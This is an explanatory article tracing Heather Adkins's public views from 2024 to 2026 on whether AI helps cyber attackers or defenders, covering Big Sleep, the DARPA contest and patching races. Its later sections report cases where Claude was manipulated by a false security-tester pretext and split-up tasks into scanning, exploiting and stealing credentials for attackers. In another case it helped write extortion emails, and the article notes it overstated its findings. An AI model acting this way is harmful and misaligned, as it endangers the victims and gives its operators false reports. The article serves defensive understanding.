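# Heather Adkins on whether AI favors cyber attackers or defenders

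## 2024: the race to find and fix software flaws

In cybersecurity, the offense-defense balance refers to whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same technology and effort. AI has reopened that question because a program that can find mistakes in code is useful to both. Heather Adkins, one of Google's most senior security engineers, has addressed it publicly many times since 2024. Her fullest statement from that year is *The Offense-Defense Balance* (2024), a podcast interview with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. She thinks AI doesn't settle the question by itself. In her view, the advantage goes to whichever side finds software flaws first, and how long it lasts depends on how fast the flaws get fixed.

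Adkins came to security through a break-in at the small internet provider where she worked in college, which she remembered in Google's *Decrypted* (2020) as exciting rather than frightening. She joined Google in 2002, helped found its security team, and by 2024 was vice president of security engineering and head of the company's Office of Cybersecurity Resilience. According to the speaker biography in InfoconDB's *Heather Adkins*, she led the response to Operation Aurora, the intrusion into Google that became public in 2010. In February 2022, the US Department of Homeland Security created a Cyber Safety Review Board to study major incidents, with Adkins as its first deputy chair, according to PBS's *Homeland Security creates new cyber safety board to review hacks*. The Trump administration fired her and the board's other members in January 2025, as Vasquez (2025) reported.

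A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not allow. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to break in. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about and so have had no time to fix. A patch is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability, but only on machines where someone installs it. The defender's dilemma is an old saying in security that an attacker must succeed once, while a defender must succeed every time.

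### Google's claim that AI could reverse the dilemma

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, Google said that AI could reverse the defender's dilemma. Two other Google vice presidents, Venables and Hansen (2024), wrote the launch post, *How AI can strengthen digital security*. Adkins promoted the initiative that week in an interview for Cybercrime Magazine's *Google Launches ‘AI Cyber Defense Initiative’ At The Munich Security Conference* (2024), but the claim was the company's. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) makes the case for it at length.

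Google blamed the dilemma on how the internet developed. Its designers wanted data to arrive reliably and gave little thought to checking who was sending it. Developers then added layers of software, each hiding the complexity beneath without removing it. Attackers can concentrate on one target, while most of the organizations worth attacking have no IT staff. An attacker who finds a zero-day in common software can also secretly use it for years.

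Google gave two reasons why AI would help defenders more than attackers, even if both had it. The first was that software is complex, and an AI system can read far more code than a person can. Developers can run it while they are still building a product and remove flaws before release. The second was that every attacker already has some skill, while tens of thousands of small organizations have almost none. Google argued that giving everyone a capable assistant would therefore improve defenders' abilities more.

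Google's evidence did not fully support its claim. Its Gemini model had fixed 15% of the bugs found by one family of testing tools, which came to hundreds of patches, and its incident responders had saved 51% of their time on written analysis. These figures can't show that defenders gained more than attackers, since Google had no matching figure for attackers. The argument from skill also has a flaw, because Google itself expected AI to help attackers with few resources, much as ready-made break-in kits had done, and a small accounting firm gets no benefit from an AI security expert until it installs one. Google sells such tools, and in the same document it argued against rules that would limit AI in critical infrastructure or let users opt out of AI security functions. To its credit, the company called success "by no means assured" and warned that without care AI might bring only another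 arms race and leave the dilemma unresolved.

Adkins gave her own view at that year's Aspen Security Forum, in a joint interview that appeared as Google's *How AI is changing the cybersecurity landscape* (2024). She was optimistic, saying that language models would help defenders find vulnerabilities and make sense of masses of monitoring data, giving them "a much-needed advantage." They would also train newcomers on the job and reduce the drudgery in a profession with a burnout problem. But she immediately added that attackers would have the same capabilities. Google had said this too in its February paper, but had gone on to predict that defenders would gain more. Adkins instead called for vigilance against automated attack platforms.

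### The argument of December 2024

By the end of 2024 she had a more definite argument. It appears throughout IST's *The Offense-Defense Balance*, released on December 19, and parts of it had appeared in her testimony to Congress two weeks earlier.

Adkins said that attacks in 2024 were more numerous and more serious than when she joined Google, with more serious people behind them, but that they mostly used the same weaknesses. She spoke of 25 "very stubborn" ones, apparently meaning the list of the most dangerous software weaknesses that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. One example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits, and the excess spills into adjacent memory, where an attacker can use it. Another is cross-site scripting, in which a website passes an attacker's code to its visitors' browsers. She thought the industry had spent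 two decades putting band-aids on these problems when it should have addressed the causes.

Attackers and defenders are both fascinated by AI and are trying everything with it. Attackers do so without any rules, and no law will change that. Adkins suspected that both sides were experimenting with AI to discover vulnerabilities. She said the winner would be whoever "runs faster at the software vulnerability problem," which meant both finding flaws and then fixing them. Google's own AI agent, Big Sleep, had already found its first real-world vulnerability by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*.

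Her interviewer, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner, said a corporate security chief had told him to expect a tenfold rise in vulnerability discovery within a year, and he worried that nobody has ten times the staff to fix the flaws. Adkins replied that teams had already been failing to keep up with patches for five to ten years. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, so that government offices that can't patch everything can at least patch those. She forecast "a difficult couple years."

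Her solution to them had three parts, on very different timescales. The most immediate was automatic updating. Companies would have to stop setting aside large teams to test and install patches by hand, and get used to software that updates itself often. She knew they would be hard to persuade in 2024, after a bad update from the security firm CrowdStrike caused a large outage, but she thought safeguards such as automatic rollback, which restores the old version if the new one causes problems, could manage the risk. In her testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Design vs. Default* (2025), she gave Google's Chrome browser, which updates without the user doing anything, as a working example.

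Adkins had seen studies, which she didn't name, suggesting that today's developers introduce most newly catalogued vulnerabilities, rather than inheriting them from old code. If so, these flaws are preventable. *7 ways we’re incorporating security by design into our products and services* (Adkins, 2024), published that October, describes giving programmers components that are safe by default, so that whole classes of mistake become hard to make. She told Congress that this approach had kept many of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's list out of Google's code. AI could extend it by flagging a buffer overflow as the programmer types it, which she estimated was about five years of research away. When Reiner mentioned reports that AI was writing a quarter of Google's new code, she described this as mostly autocomplete.

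The most distant prospect was systems that notice an attack, identify the vulnerability behind it and patch themselves immediately. Adkins expected systems to be "relatively self healing" by 2050. Reiner was surprised that it would take so long. She said the technology would come sooner, but businesses, auditors and engineers would need time to get comfortable with it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Adkins. Suppose a defender and an attacker are looking for the same flaw. The defender finds it on day 10, has a patch on day 40, and has the patch installed on every machine by day 100. The attacker has a working exploit on day 60 and can break into unpatched machines until day 100, so the exposure lasts 40 days.

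If AI makes discovery ten times faster for both sides and nothing else changes, the defender finds the flaw on day 1 and the attacker is ready on day 6. This assumes the attacker's 60 days were all spent searching, which favors the attacker. Writing the patch still takes 30 days and installing it everywhere takes another 60, so the last machine isn't safe until day 91. Exposure more than doubles, to 85 days, even though the defender found the flaw first.

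| | Defender finds the flaw | Patching and installation take | Last machine safe | Attacker's exploit ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | day 10 | 90 days | day 100 | day 60 | 40 days |
| AI speeds discovery only | day 1 | 90 days | day 91 | day 6 | 85 days |
| AI speeds repair as well | day 1 | 9 days | day 10 | day 6 | 4 days |

In general, the exposure lasts d + r − a days, or zero if that is negative, where d is the day the defender finds the flaw, r is the total time for patching and installation, and a is the day the attacker's exploit is ready. Faster searching reduced d by 9 days and a by 54. The attacker gained more because searching was most of his work and only a tenth of the defender's. To return to the original 40 days of exposure, the defender would have to cut r from 90 days to 45.

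Real patching data also suggest that the main delay is in installing patches, the bottleneck Adkins pointed to. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) used historical delays to model the race to find and fix flaws. About 80% of vulnerabilities already had a patch on the day they were disclosed, but after 100 days only about half of all machines had patches for half of all vulnerabilities. In the model, making installation five times faster cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25%, while making patch-writing instantaneous cut it by about 13%. If AI wrote both patches and exploits instantly but installation stayed slow, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without it. Lohn and Jackson stressed that their parameters were uncertain, and the figures predate current AI systems. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*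 (2026) also judged installation harder to speed up than an attacker's work, because it requires coordination between teams and a faulty patch can cause damage. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) likewise describes discovery accelerating while repair lags behind.

The example follows a single flaw, but a defender also has to worry about how many more there are. Lohn and Jackson modeled discovery as a power law, in which new flaws turn up at a rate of a·t^(−b) after a search has gone on for a time t. Here a is now the initial pace, and b is how quickly discoveries slow down. If b is above 1, the total is finite, and a faster search finds the flaws sooner, perhaps before the product is on sale. Basic fuzzing, which throws scrambled inputs at a program until it crashes, has a b of roughly 3. For crowds of human bug hunters, b is about 0.4, and the total never stops growing. It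 rises as t^0.6, so searching ten times as fast yields about four times as many flaws by any given date.

So an AI that is just a faster fuzzer should help defenders, while one that searches with human inventiveness might keep finding flaws faster than anyone can install the fixes. Adkins did not discuss this in the interview, and Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* still counts the abundance of vulnerabilities among the unknowns. The possibility that AI will keep outpacing the fixes makes the second part of her program, safer code from the start, look more important than it would if defenders could find every flaw by searching.

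Some machines can't be patched. At the House hearing, another witness, Srinivas Mukkamala, said that only 68,000 of more than 268,000 known vulnerabilities could be patched. The equipment that runs power plants and waterworks can stay in service for 30 years, often with no means of updating it. For such equipment, Adkins's answer was fast recovery. She pointed to Ukraine, where operators had reduced the impact of cyberattacks on infrastructure by restoring systems within minutes or hours. She suggested holding utilities to a recovery time while better-designed equipment is phased in over five or ten years. That seems right, but it is a different strategy from fixing flaws faster, and it concedes that some attacks will succeed.

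### What attackers were doing with AI

When Reiner asked what new things attackers had done with AI, Adkins said she hadn't seen any. Attackers had little need for new methods when the old ones worked so well. They were using AI to write more convincing phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files), translate their lures into other languages, fool company help desks with deepfakes, and combine data from past breaches into profiles of their victims. Google's February paper had similarly described AI as playing a limited part in break-ins, mostly by helping attackers deceive people.

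She qualified this in two ways. Many language models come from outside the West, and it might be quite some time before companies like Google saw how attackers were using them, so she wouldn't be surprised if novel attacks already existed. The rising rate of zero-days also puzzled her. It suggested to her that some sort of automation was at work, but she didn't know whether language models were involved.

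The zero-day clue is weaker than it sounded. Google's threat analysts count the zero-days they learn attackers have used, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives their totals as 63 in 2022, 98 in 2023 and 75 in 2024. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) later revised the 2023 and 2024 counts to 100 and 78, added 90 for 2025, and judged that the numbers were stabilizing. Adkins was speaking in December 2024, so she could not have had the full count for that year. The totals also leave out zero-days that attackers used without getting caught, so they can't rule out the automation she suspected, but they give little reason to infer it.

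Reiner's last question about attackers concerned AI agents, language models that use tools and take many steps toward a goal with little human direction. Adkins had said that defenders should give each agent a narrow role and measure its performance, as they would with an employee. Attackers don't need to set such limits, but she thought they would have many of the same problems. An agent clever enough to "hack the planet" might stop working for its owner, report him to the police, or carelessly expose him. She compared such an agent to the internet worms SQL Slammer and Conficker, which spread so widely that the attackers behind them could no longer use them.

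The difficulty is greater for government hackers because their first priority is not to get caught, and an agent may not understand everything it must avoid doing to stay hidden. Adkins expected a lot of experimentation and an internet that would be "a little bit messy for a while." She thought attackers might need some time to work out how to use agents at all in serious operations.

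## August to October 2025: AI-found bugs and a six-month warning

In August 2025, Adkins made three statements that are hard to reconcile. She announced that Google's Big Sleep agent had found 20 vulnerabilities in widely used software. She told NBC News that she had not yet seen AI find anything novel. Later that month, she co-signed a warning that AI could break cyber defense within six months. She repeated the warning in October in an essay with two co-authors.

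### How Big Sleep works

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, a system that Glazunov and Brand (2024) described at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Naptime gives a language model the tools a human researcher would use. The model can look up any function in a code browser and see where the rest of the program uses it. It can also write short Python scripts to build precise inputs, then run the program on them in a debugger and inspect what happens. When the model reports success, a separate controller checks whether the program really crashed instead of relying on the model's account of the flaw.

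With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo's score on one set of buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00, given up to 20 attempts per test. Glazunov and Brand warned against reading too much into this result, because a test program always contains a bug and the way to send it input is always clear. In real research, much of the work is deciding where to look.

Big Sleep makes that decision easier by looking for variants of known flaws. Google Project Zero (2024) describes the run in which the agent found its first real vulnerability. Researchers gave it recent changes to the code of SQLite, a database engine built into many programs, and asked it to look for related problems that the changes had not fixed. The agent guessed that SQLite mishandled certain conditions in database queries. Its first test failed because it relied on a module missing from that copy of SQLite. The agent searched the code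 for a substitute and wrote a new query that caused a crash, although the bug was slightly different from the one it had suspected.

It worked out the cause only afterward. SQLite identifies columns by number and uses −1 as a special value for a row's own ID. One function did not allow for this value, so a one-line query about a row ID made the function write to memory just before the start of a list. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in October 2024, on the day they heard of it. It never reached an official release, so no users were exposed, which is the best possible result for defenders in the race Adkins describes.

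Project Zero then tried to find the same bug by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time. The standard fuzzing setup for SQLite had left out the component that contained the bug. The team still thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as good as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

### The SQLite case of July 2025

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, known only to attackers, who were about to use it. The company believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw.

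People did more of the work than that suggests. A Google spokesperson told The Record, in *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, that the company's threat analysts had seen signs of attackers preparing a zero-day but couldn't tell which vulnerability it was. They passed their few clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. The flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, CVE Program's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits Google analyst Vlad Stolyarov "with assistance from Google Big Sleep."

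In *SQLite*, Coopersmith (2025) quotes Google's technical report on the flaw. When a query refers to more than 32,767 columns, the number SQLite uses to track them no longer fits in the space set aside for it and turns negative. SQLite then reads and writes outside the memory it should use, which could let an attacker run their own code. The developers fixed the flaw within two days of Google's report.

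Google's announcement called the flaw critical, but the severity score Google supplied for the catalogue was 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high. An attacker could use the flaw only if he could already feed his own database commands to a program, and SQLite's developers said few real applications allow that. Google declined to identify the attackers or describe the clues, so outsiders can't judge how close the attack was.

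If Google's account is right, though, defenders with very little information still beat the attackers, with AI's help. The fix then had to reach other companies that build SQLite into their own products. The catalogue entry lists two Siemens products whose older versions contain the flaw.

### Twenty more bugs

Adkins announced Big Sleep's "first 20 vulnerabilities" on August 4, in a post that Dataconomy (2025) reproduced. They were in open-source software such as the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported that they came from a large-scale run of the agent and that their potential impact ranged from low to high. Google withheld the details because the developers had not yet fixed the flaws. According to Open Source For You's *Without Human Input, Google's Big Sleep Finds 20 Open Source Vulnerabilities*,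 the agent found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and a human analyst checked the reports before Google sent them.

The announcement showed that Big Sleep could work on many kinds of software, but this defensive AI also gave other people more work, adding to the staffing problem discussed in the 2024 interview. In *fuzzer and security issues*, a post to FFmpeg's mailing list, a maintainer named Michael counted 17 open security vulnerabilities from automated fuzzing alone. He noted that new issues seemed to be arriving faster and that some reports now came entirely from AI, naming Big Sleep. The steady stream of security issues was one reason the project's next major release was late.

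### "The beginning of the beginning"

Adkins told NBC News that month that AI hacking was at "the beginning of the beginning." *Report claims 'the era of AI hacking has arrived'*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes her saying she hadn't "seen anybody find something novel" with AI and that it was "just kind of doing what we already know how to do." She added that this "will advance."

She was calling the bugs "novel", whereas her similar-sounding remark in 2024 was about attackers' methods. Nobody had reported Big Sleep's finds before, but they were familiar kinds of mistake that a person could have found. Both SQLite flaws, for instance, involve writing outside a permitted stretch of memory, much like the buffer overflows she had complained about in 2024.

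She also told NBC that things would become dangerous once someone released a free AI hacking tool. Such a release is a useful marker because even a tool that does only what experts already know how to do could make a large difference to a criminal who isn't an expert.

Others were less worried. Alexei Bulazel, a White House cyber official, expected AI to favor defenders, and some researchers thought the threat was overstated. Tom's Hardware said it was too early to declare an era of AI hacking, since people were mostly using AI to speed up their own work. It cited Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool used in billions of devices. By his count, about 20% of the security reports curl received in 2025 were AI "slop," and by early July only about 5% of that year's reports had described real vulnerabilities.

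Stenberg's figures are good evidence that many people were using AI badly, but weaker evidence that attackers had little to gain from it. Big Sleep avoids most slop by requiring a crash, and attackers can do the same. They can test an AI's guesses in private and throw away the failures, while a maintainer has to read whatever strangers send him.

### The six-month warning

In late August, Adkins published a LinkedIn post with Gadi Evron, who was building an AI security company called Knostic. In *The AI Vulnerability Cataclysm is Coming*, Adkins and Evron (2025) wrote that the cataclysm was "six months away, but hopefully longer." They then described it as possible rather than certain: "Within six months, AI could make exploitation so fast it breaks cyber defense." It is hard to judge whether the forecast came true because they did not explain why they chose six months or what would count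 as defense having broken.

They led with three pieces of evidence:

- An AI system from the company XBOW had reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws.
- Teams in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had found 54 vulnerabilities "in four hours," and their tools were now open source.
- Big Sleep had found dozens of vulnerabilities.

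All three are about finding flaws, whereas the warning was about exploiting them. To connect the two, Adkins and Evron pointed to APT28, a Russian hacking group that was already using language models during its operations, and predicted that automatic exploit writing would be among the next developments. They also argued that AI coding assistants were producing large amounts of insecure code. This would give attackers and defenders more flaws to find, and it conflicts with Adkins's hope in 2024 that AI would catch programmers' mistakes as they typed.

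The post also concedes that fuzzing and static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it, "still surpass many agents." That fits what Project Zero had written about Big Sleep. The six-month deadline therefore depended on how fast agents would improve, though this does not refute the warning, since an attacker can use a fuzzer and an agent together.

In the long run, Adkins and Evron hoped for systems that could detect attacks and adapt to them as they happened. Most of their advice for the meantime would have been good even without AI. They advised organizations to retire old systems, delete unused code and restrict which programs can run, so that attackers have less to aim at. Removing a program, unlike patching it faster, also means that nobody has to patch it again. When buying software, organizations should demand proof of its security and the ability to patch it while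 it is running. They should also search their own systems for flaws, reward outsiders who report them and support open-source projects. Adkins and Evron's less usual suggestion was to set traps and plant false information, which can mislead intruders whatever tools they use.

The warning is compatible with the NBC interview. In the interview, Adkins described the bugs AI was finding at the time, and in the post, published later that month, she and Evron described how fast attackers might soon use them. Even without new kinds of bug, attackers could harm defenders who take months to install patches if working exploits for ordinary flaws start to appear within hours. Still, the post was much more alarmed in tone than the interview.

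### The October essay

Evron and Adkins then wrote a longer essay with Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security. It appeared in the magazine *CSO* and on Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, as *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. They argued that an AI agent needs to beat people in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful to an attacker. An agent with a beginner's skills is still a serious problem if it can attack thousands of companies at once. They expected agents to eventually excel in all four.

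The essay's point about time bears most directly on Adkins's argument. Defenders have long assumed that they have some time to install a patch after a vulnerability becomes public, and that keeping the details secret holds attackers back. The three authors wrote that this "is no longer the case." Their best evidence was a research team that had quickly reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information alone. In the worked example above, installing the patch everywhere took 60 days. If attackers can build an exploit as soon as the patch comes out, all 60 days are dangerous, even if the attackers hadn't known about the flaw before then. It would have been fairer to say that defenders can no longer safely make these assumptions, because reproducing a flaw in a laboratory is easier than using it against a defended target, and the essay has no figures on how quickly real attackers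 were doing so.

Adkins and her co-authors also wrote that AI agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers in sophistication." This claim is harder to reconcile with the interview than the August post is, because it describes the present. It is also in tension with their remark in the same essay that the most skilled people would probably keep an edge for now. Their main examples don't resolve whether agents already match elite hackers.

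They credited XBOW with finding over 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months. XBOW counted nearly 1,060 submissions, which its AI had produced automatically and its staff had reviewed before sending. According to TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard*, companies had fixed 132 of the reported flaws and accepted another 303. They had marked 208 reports as duplicates and 209 as informative, and 125 were still under review. Companies had therefore accepted about 435 submissions, or 41%. That is still an impressive total from real products. But these companies had invited people to look for flaws, and XBOW's system did not have to stay hidden or do anything with what it found.

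According to the essay, seven teams in DARPA's contest found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) states that these flaws were synthetic. The organizers had planted 63 such flaws in copies of real open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive also reported four hours of cloud computing per team, but Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), using the organizers' database, found in *SoK* that the final ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

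Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software in the lab, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java, where an input often has to be valid before it can reach the bug. This only partly supports the concession in the August post, because the older tool found about half the flaws and the teams' systems found many of those it missed.

A team proved a flaw by supplying an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing it. Teams didn't have to break into a company, steal a password or avoid a security team. The scoring also favored repair, with up to six points for a patch and up to two for proving a flaw. The systems patched 43 of the planted flaws, and teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted and wrote 11 patches for them. By March 2026, the finalists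 had used their systems to find 83 more in important software, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The contest is therefore better evidence for AI-assisted defense than for an approaching collapse, although publishing the tools also gave attackers the parts that find flaws.

Ukraine's national cyber response team found the Russian malware in July 2025. During an attack, it used a language model to write commands for exploring a computer and stealing data, which an intruder does once his software is on the machine. The case shows real attackers using AI in a live operation, as the authors say, but it doesn't show AI finding a vulnerability or breaking in.

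**The extortion case** comes closest to what they feared. In August, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a criminal who used its model, Claude, to explore networks, break into them and collect victims' credentials. Claude also chose which data to steal, worked out how much to demand and helped write the extortion emails. Unlike a contest, this case involved AI breaking into real organizations. It also fits Adkins's remark to NBC, since criminals already knew how to do each of these steps and AI let them work faster and on a larger scale.

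Adkins had said in the interview that the danger would come with a free AI hacking tool. Two months later, she and her co-authors described attack tools as "increasingly free for anyone to use," though their essay did not connect this to the interview. They mentioned Villager, a Chinese company's tool that uses the DeepSeek model to automate whole chains of attack. They also cited a report that hackers were using another tool, HexStrike-AI, to build agents that could break into networks and stay there. By the standard Adkins gave in the interview, the dangerous period had begun, although the essay does not establish how much damage these tools had done.

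### Four phases of defense

The second half of the essay is about what defenders might do, and its authors labeled all of it speculation. They imagined four overlapping phases.

AI would first take over researchers' routine work and let many more people look for vulnerabilities, much as earlier software had opened up reverse engineering, which means working out how a program works without its source code. Companies would then turn this research into a continuous operation, which the essay calls VulnOps. A company would have AI search all of its software and follow a repeatable process for handling the results, instead of hiring experts to inspect a product now and then.

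Next, AI would find and patch flaws while software was being written, before it reached users. The authors call this continuous discovery and continuous repair. It is the most promising of the four, because defenders don't have to race attackers over a flaw that never ships. Big Sleep caught its first SQLite flaw before release, and the DARPA results suggest that AI could handle much of the patching too.

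The last phase is the self-healing network, in which an organization uses AI to find flaws in software it bought and patch them without waiting for the vendor. That would remove one of the delays in Adkins's race. But a patch the vendor never tested might be wrong or break something else, and it isn't clear who would be liable or whether the customer would have the right to make the change. In 2024 Adkins expected questions of trust to delay self-healing systems until about 2050, and the essay gives no new date.

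## November 2025 to January 2026: attack tools, barriers and repairs

On November 11, 2025, a month after the *CSO* essay appeared, Adkins recorded an episode of the Prodcast, Google's podcast about keeping large computer systems running. Google released the episode, *The One With Heather Adkins*, in January 2026. She sounded much calmer in it than in her August warning, saying that AI-driven hacking was real and on its way but that nobody should be surprised or scared by it.

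Most attackers, she said, were using language models for the same reason as businesses, to be more productive. An office worker has a model summarize a 4,000-page paper, and an attacker has one write and translate phishing emails, as she had already reported in 2024. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reports that Google's threat analysts had described attackers' use of AI in early 2025 in similar terms. By November, though, Adkins was also seeing attackers hand whole tasks to language models. Her example was polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its own code. Some attackers had begun using a language model to generate a new version for each use. The idea was about 25 years old, but AI made it easy to do on a large scale.

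She thought basic antivirus software would probably miss these programs. Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence for Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, was less worried. In CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, he says that much of the malware that language models write draws on exploits already published online, and that most monitoring tools detect it easily. They may both be right, because a scanner that looks for known code can miss a rewritten copy, while one that monitors what programs do can still detect the copy stealing passwords.

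Adkins most feared a future end-to-end attack tool that would carry out a whole intrusion on one instruction. Someone would type "please go hack company" and name a target, and the tool would identify the company's software, look for a vulnerability in it, send phishing messages, break in, move through the network and steal the data. She said defenders were "on a glide path" toward this and could already see the first tools appearing.

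### The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed

Two days after the recording, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that attackers had already used something close to that tool in September. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

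The hackers built a system around Claude that split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing. A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, found a vulnerability and wrote an exploit. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected login details, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the use of the stolen logins and decided what to take.

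Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and, in a shorter summary, that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The system still wasn't the tool Adkins had described, because it relied on people for those decisions. The longest review in Anthropic's examples lasted 20 minutes. At that rate, six decisions would take two hours per target, or 60 hours for all 30 targets, which two people could do in about a week. This estimate leaves out the work of building the system, but it suggests that attackers can get much of the scale Adkins feared while keeping people involved.

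The attackers did have to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings, reporting login details that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

One reason for caution about the case is that nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which named no victims and published no technical traces that other security companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic also first wrote in its summary that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and had to correct this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* went further than Anthropic's own account by presenting the campaign as a fully automated attack, of a kind that experts had thought was 12 to 18 months away.

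Albert Ziegler, head of AI at XBOW, whose bug-finding system appeared in the August warning, thought the campaign showed real advantages for attackers, but that how independently AI could work varied greatly by task. According to CyberScoop, he said that a single agent eventually loses track of what it is doing, while several agents working together often lock each other out. He compared a model told to find an exploit with a dog told to fetch a ball, which is so eager to please that it may bring back a clump of leaves and insist it is the ball. XBOW sells this kind of automation and has no obvious reason to play down its abilities, which makes his doubts more credible.

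The Chinese group mostly used free, publicly available hacking tools and put its own effort into connecting them to Claude. Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025) raised a related issue with Adkins in December when it asked whether autonomous attack tools would stay with governments and top criminal groups or reach average attackers within six to 12 months. It also asked what the AI equivalent of Metasploit would be. Metasploit is a free toolkit of ready-made exploits that people can use without knowing how to write their own. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the group shared its system. But because most of the parts were public, someone else could build a similar system and give it away, which is the danger Adkins had described to NBC in August.

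### Why Adkins thought defenders could cope

Adkins said on the Prodcast that anyone who has used a language model for research knows it can send you in an unproductive direction. She expected AI hackers to waste a lot of time on things that don't work, as human hackers do, though less predictably. Each extra layer of defense would therefore make their work harder. She compared good security to a castle, with its moat, thick walls and inner keep, and bad security to a bonbon, which is hard outside and soft inside.

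Claude's useless login details fit her prediction. But wasted effort matters less to an attacker whose agent can try something new every second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets past each of three barriers one time in five. A single attempt succeeds 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% with only one barrier. If the agent can make 100 independent attempts, it has a 55% chance of getting in. If the defender notices and shuts it out after ten attempts, the chance is only 8%. So the barriers help much more if someone is watching for failed attempts.

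Adkins's approach to an intrusion already under way was to limit the damage and find out as quickly as possible where the attack started and which machines and data the intruder might have touched. Defenders need to know this to cut off all the intruder's access. She advised companies to automate this work before they need it. Defenders also have to anticipate an intruder's next move, as in chess, and she expected this to change completely once they couldn't tell whether they were facing a person or an AI agent.

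AI can help with the response too. Google's first major denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a website with traffic, came while most of the company was away on a ski trip. Adkins and a handful of colleagues spent a couple of days writing scripts to find where the traffic was coming from. She thought a language model could now do that in seconds, leaving people to decide how to respond.

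She also expected red teams, the hackers whom large companies pay to attack them, to get the same end-to-end tools as real attackers. Companies could then practice against these tools and build defenses. The espionage campaign exposed a difficulty with this, since the attackers had got Claude to cooperate by posing as friendly testers. At a House hearing in December, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why a request for help in finding vulnerabilities hadn't been flagged immediately. Red teams make the same request, so an AI company that refused everyone would take the tool away from honest testers. Attackers would find other ways to get the technology, Anthropic's Logan Graham told the hearing.

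Adkins took her last reason from medicine, where some drug researchers look for a single problem in the body that leads to 30 diseases, so that solving it would deal with them all. She wanted security teams to look for similar points in a network, where one improvement makes everything harder to attack. She suggested access management, the controls that determine who can use which systems.

The espionage case supports that choice. Claude spread through networks by taking credentials from one system and trying them on others, so tighter limits on what each credential could open would have slowed it down. Adkins also recommended familiar precautions, such as installing updates and using strong two-factor authentication, which Google employees do with physical security keys. These keys protect people's logins, but Claude also took certificates from the settings of the victims' systems, and a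 company has to restrict those separately.

### Writing patches and checking them

Barriers give defenders time, but the vulnerability remains until someone fixes it. Google's AI agent for this work, CodeMender, writes and checks patches. Google Cloud describes it as the successor to Naptime and Big Sleep in the company's long effort to automate security work.

Checking a patch is harder than checking that a flaw exists. When Big Sleep reports a flaw, a crash shows that something is wrong. A patch has to stop the crash while keeping the rest of the program working, since deleting the whole feature would also stop the crash. It also has to fix the cause of the flaw, or a slightly different input may trigger it again. Big Sleep found its first SQLite vulnerability by looking for flaws that remained after incomplete patches.

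On the Prodcast, Adkins described a "really great debate" among security engineers about whether to accept AI-written fixes blindly or have a person review each one. She didn't take a side, and said the arguments were changing every week. If CodeMender writes a patch in minutes but a busy engineer takes two weeks to approve it, users are still exposed for two weeks. Without review, a bad patch could reach millions of machines and cause the kind of damage seen in the CrowdStrike outage.

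She advised running many small experiments within safe limits and abandoning whatever didn't help, even if that meant the first 600 or 700. She doubted that anyone could predict how people would end up using AI, and that uncertainty applies to her own forecasts too. When electricity was new, she said, military planners imagined weapons that would zap soldiers, but electricity changed war by improving the railways that carried supplies.

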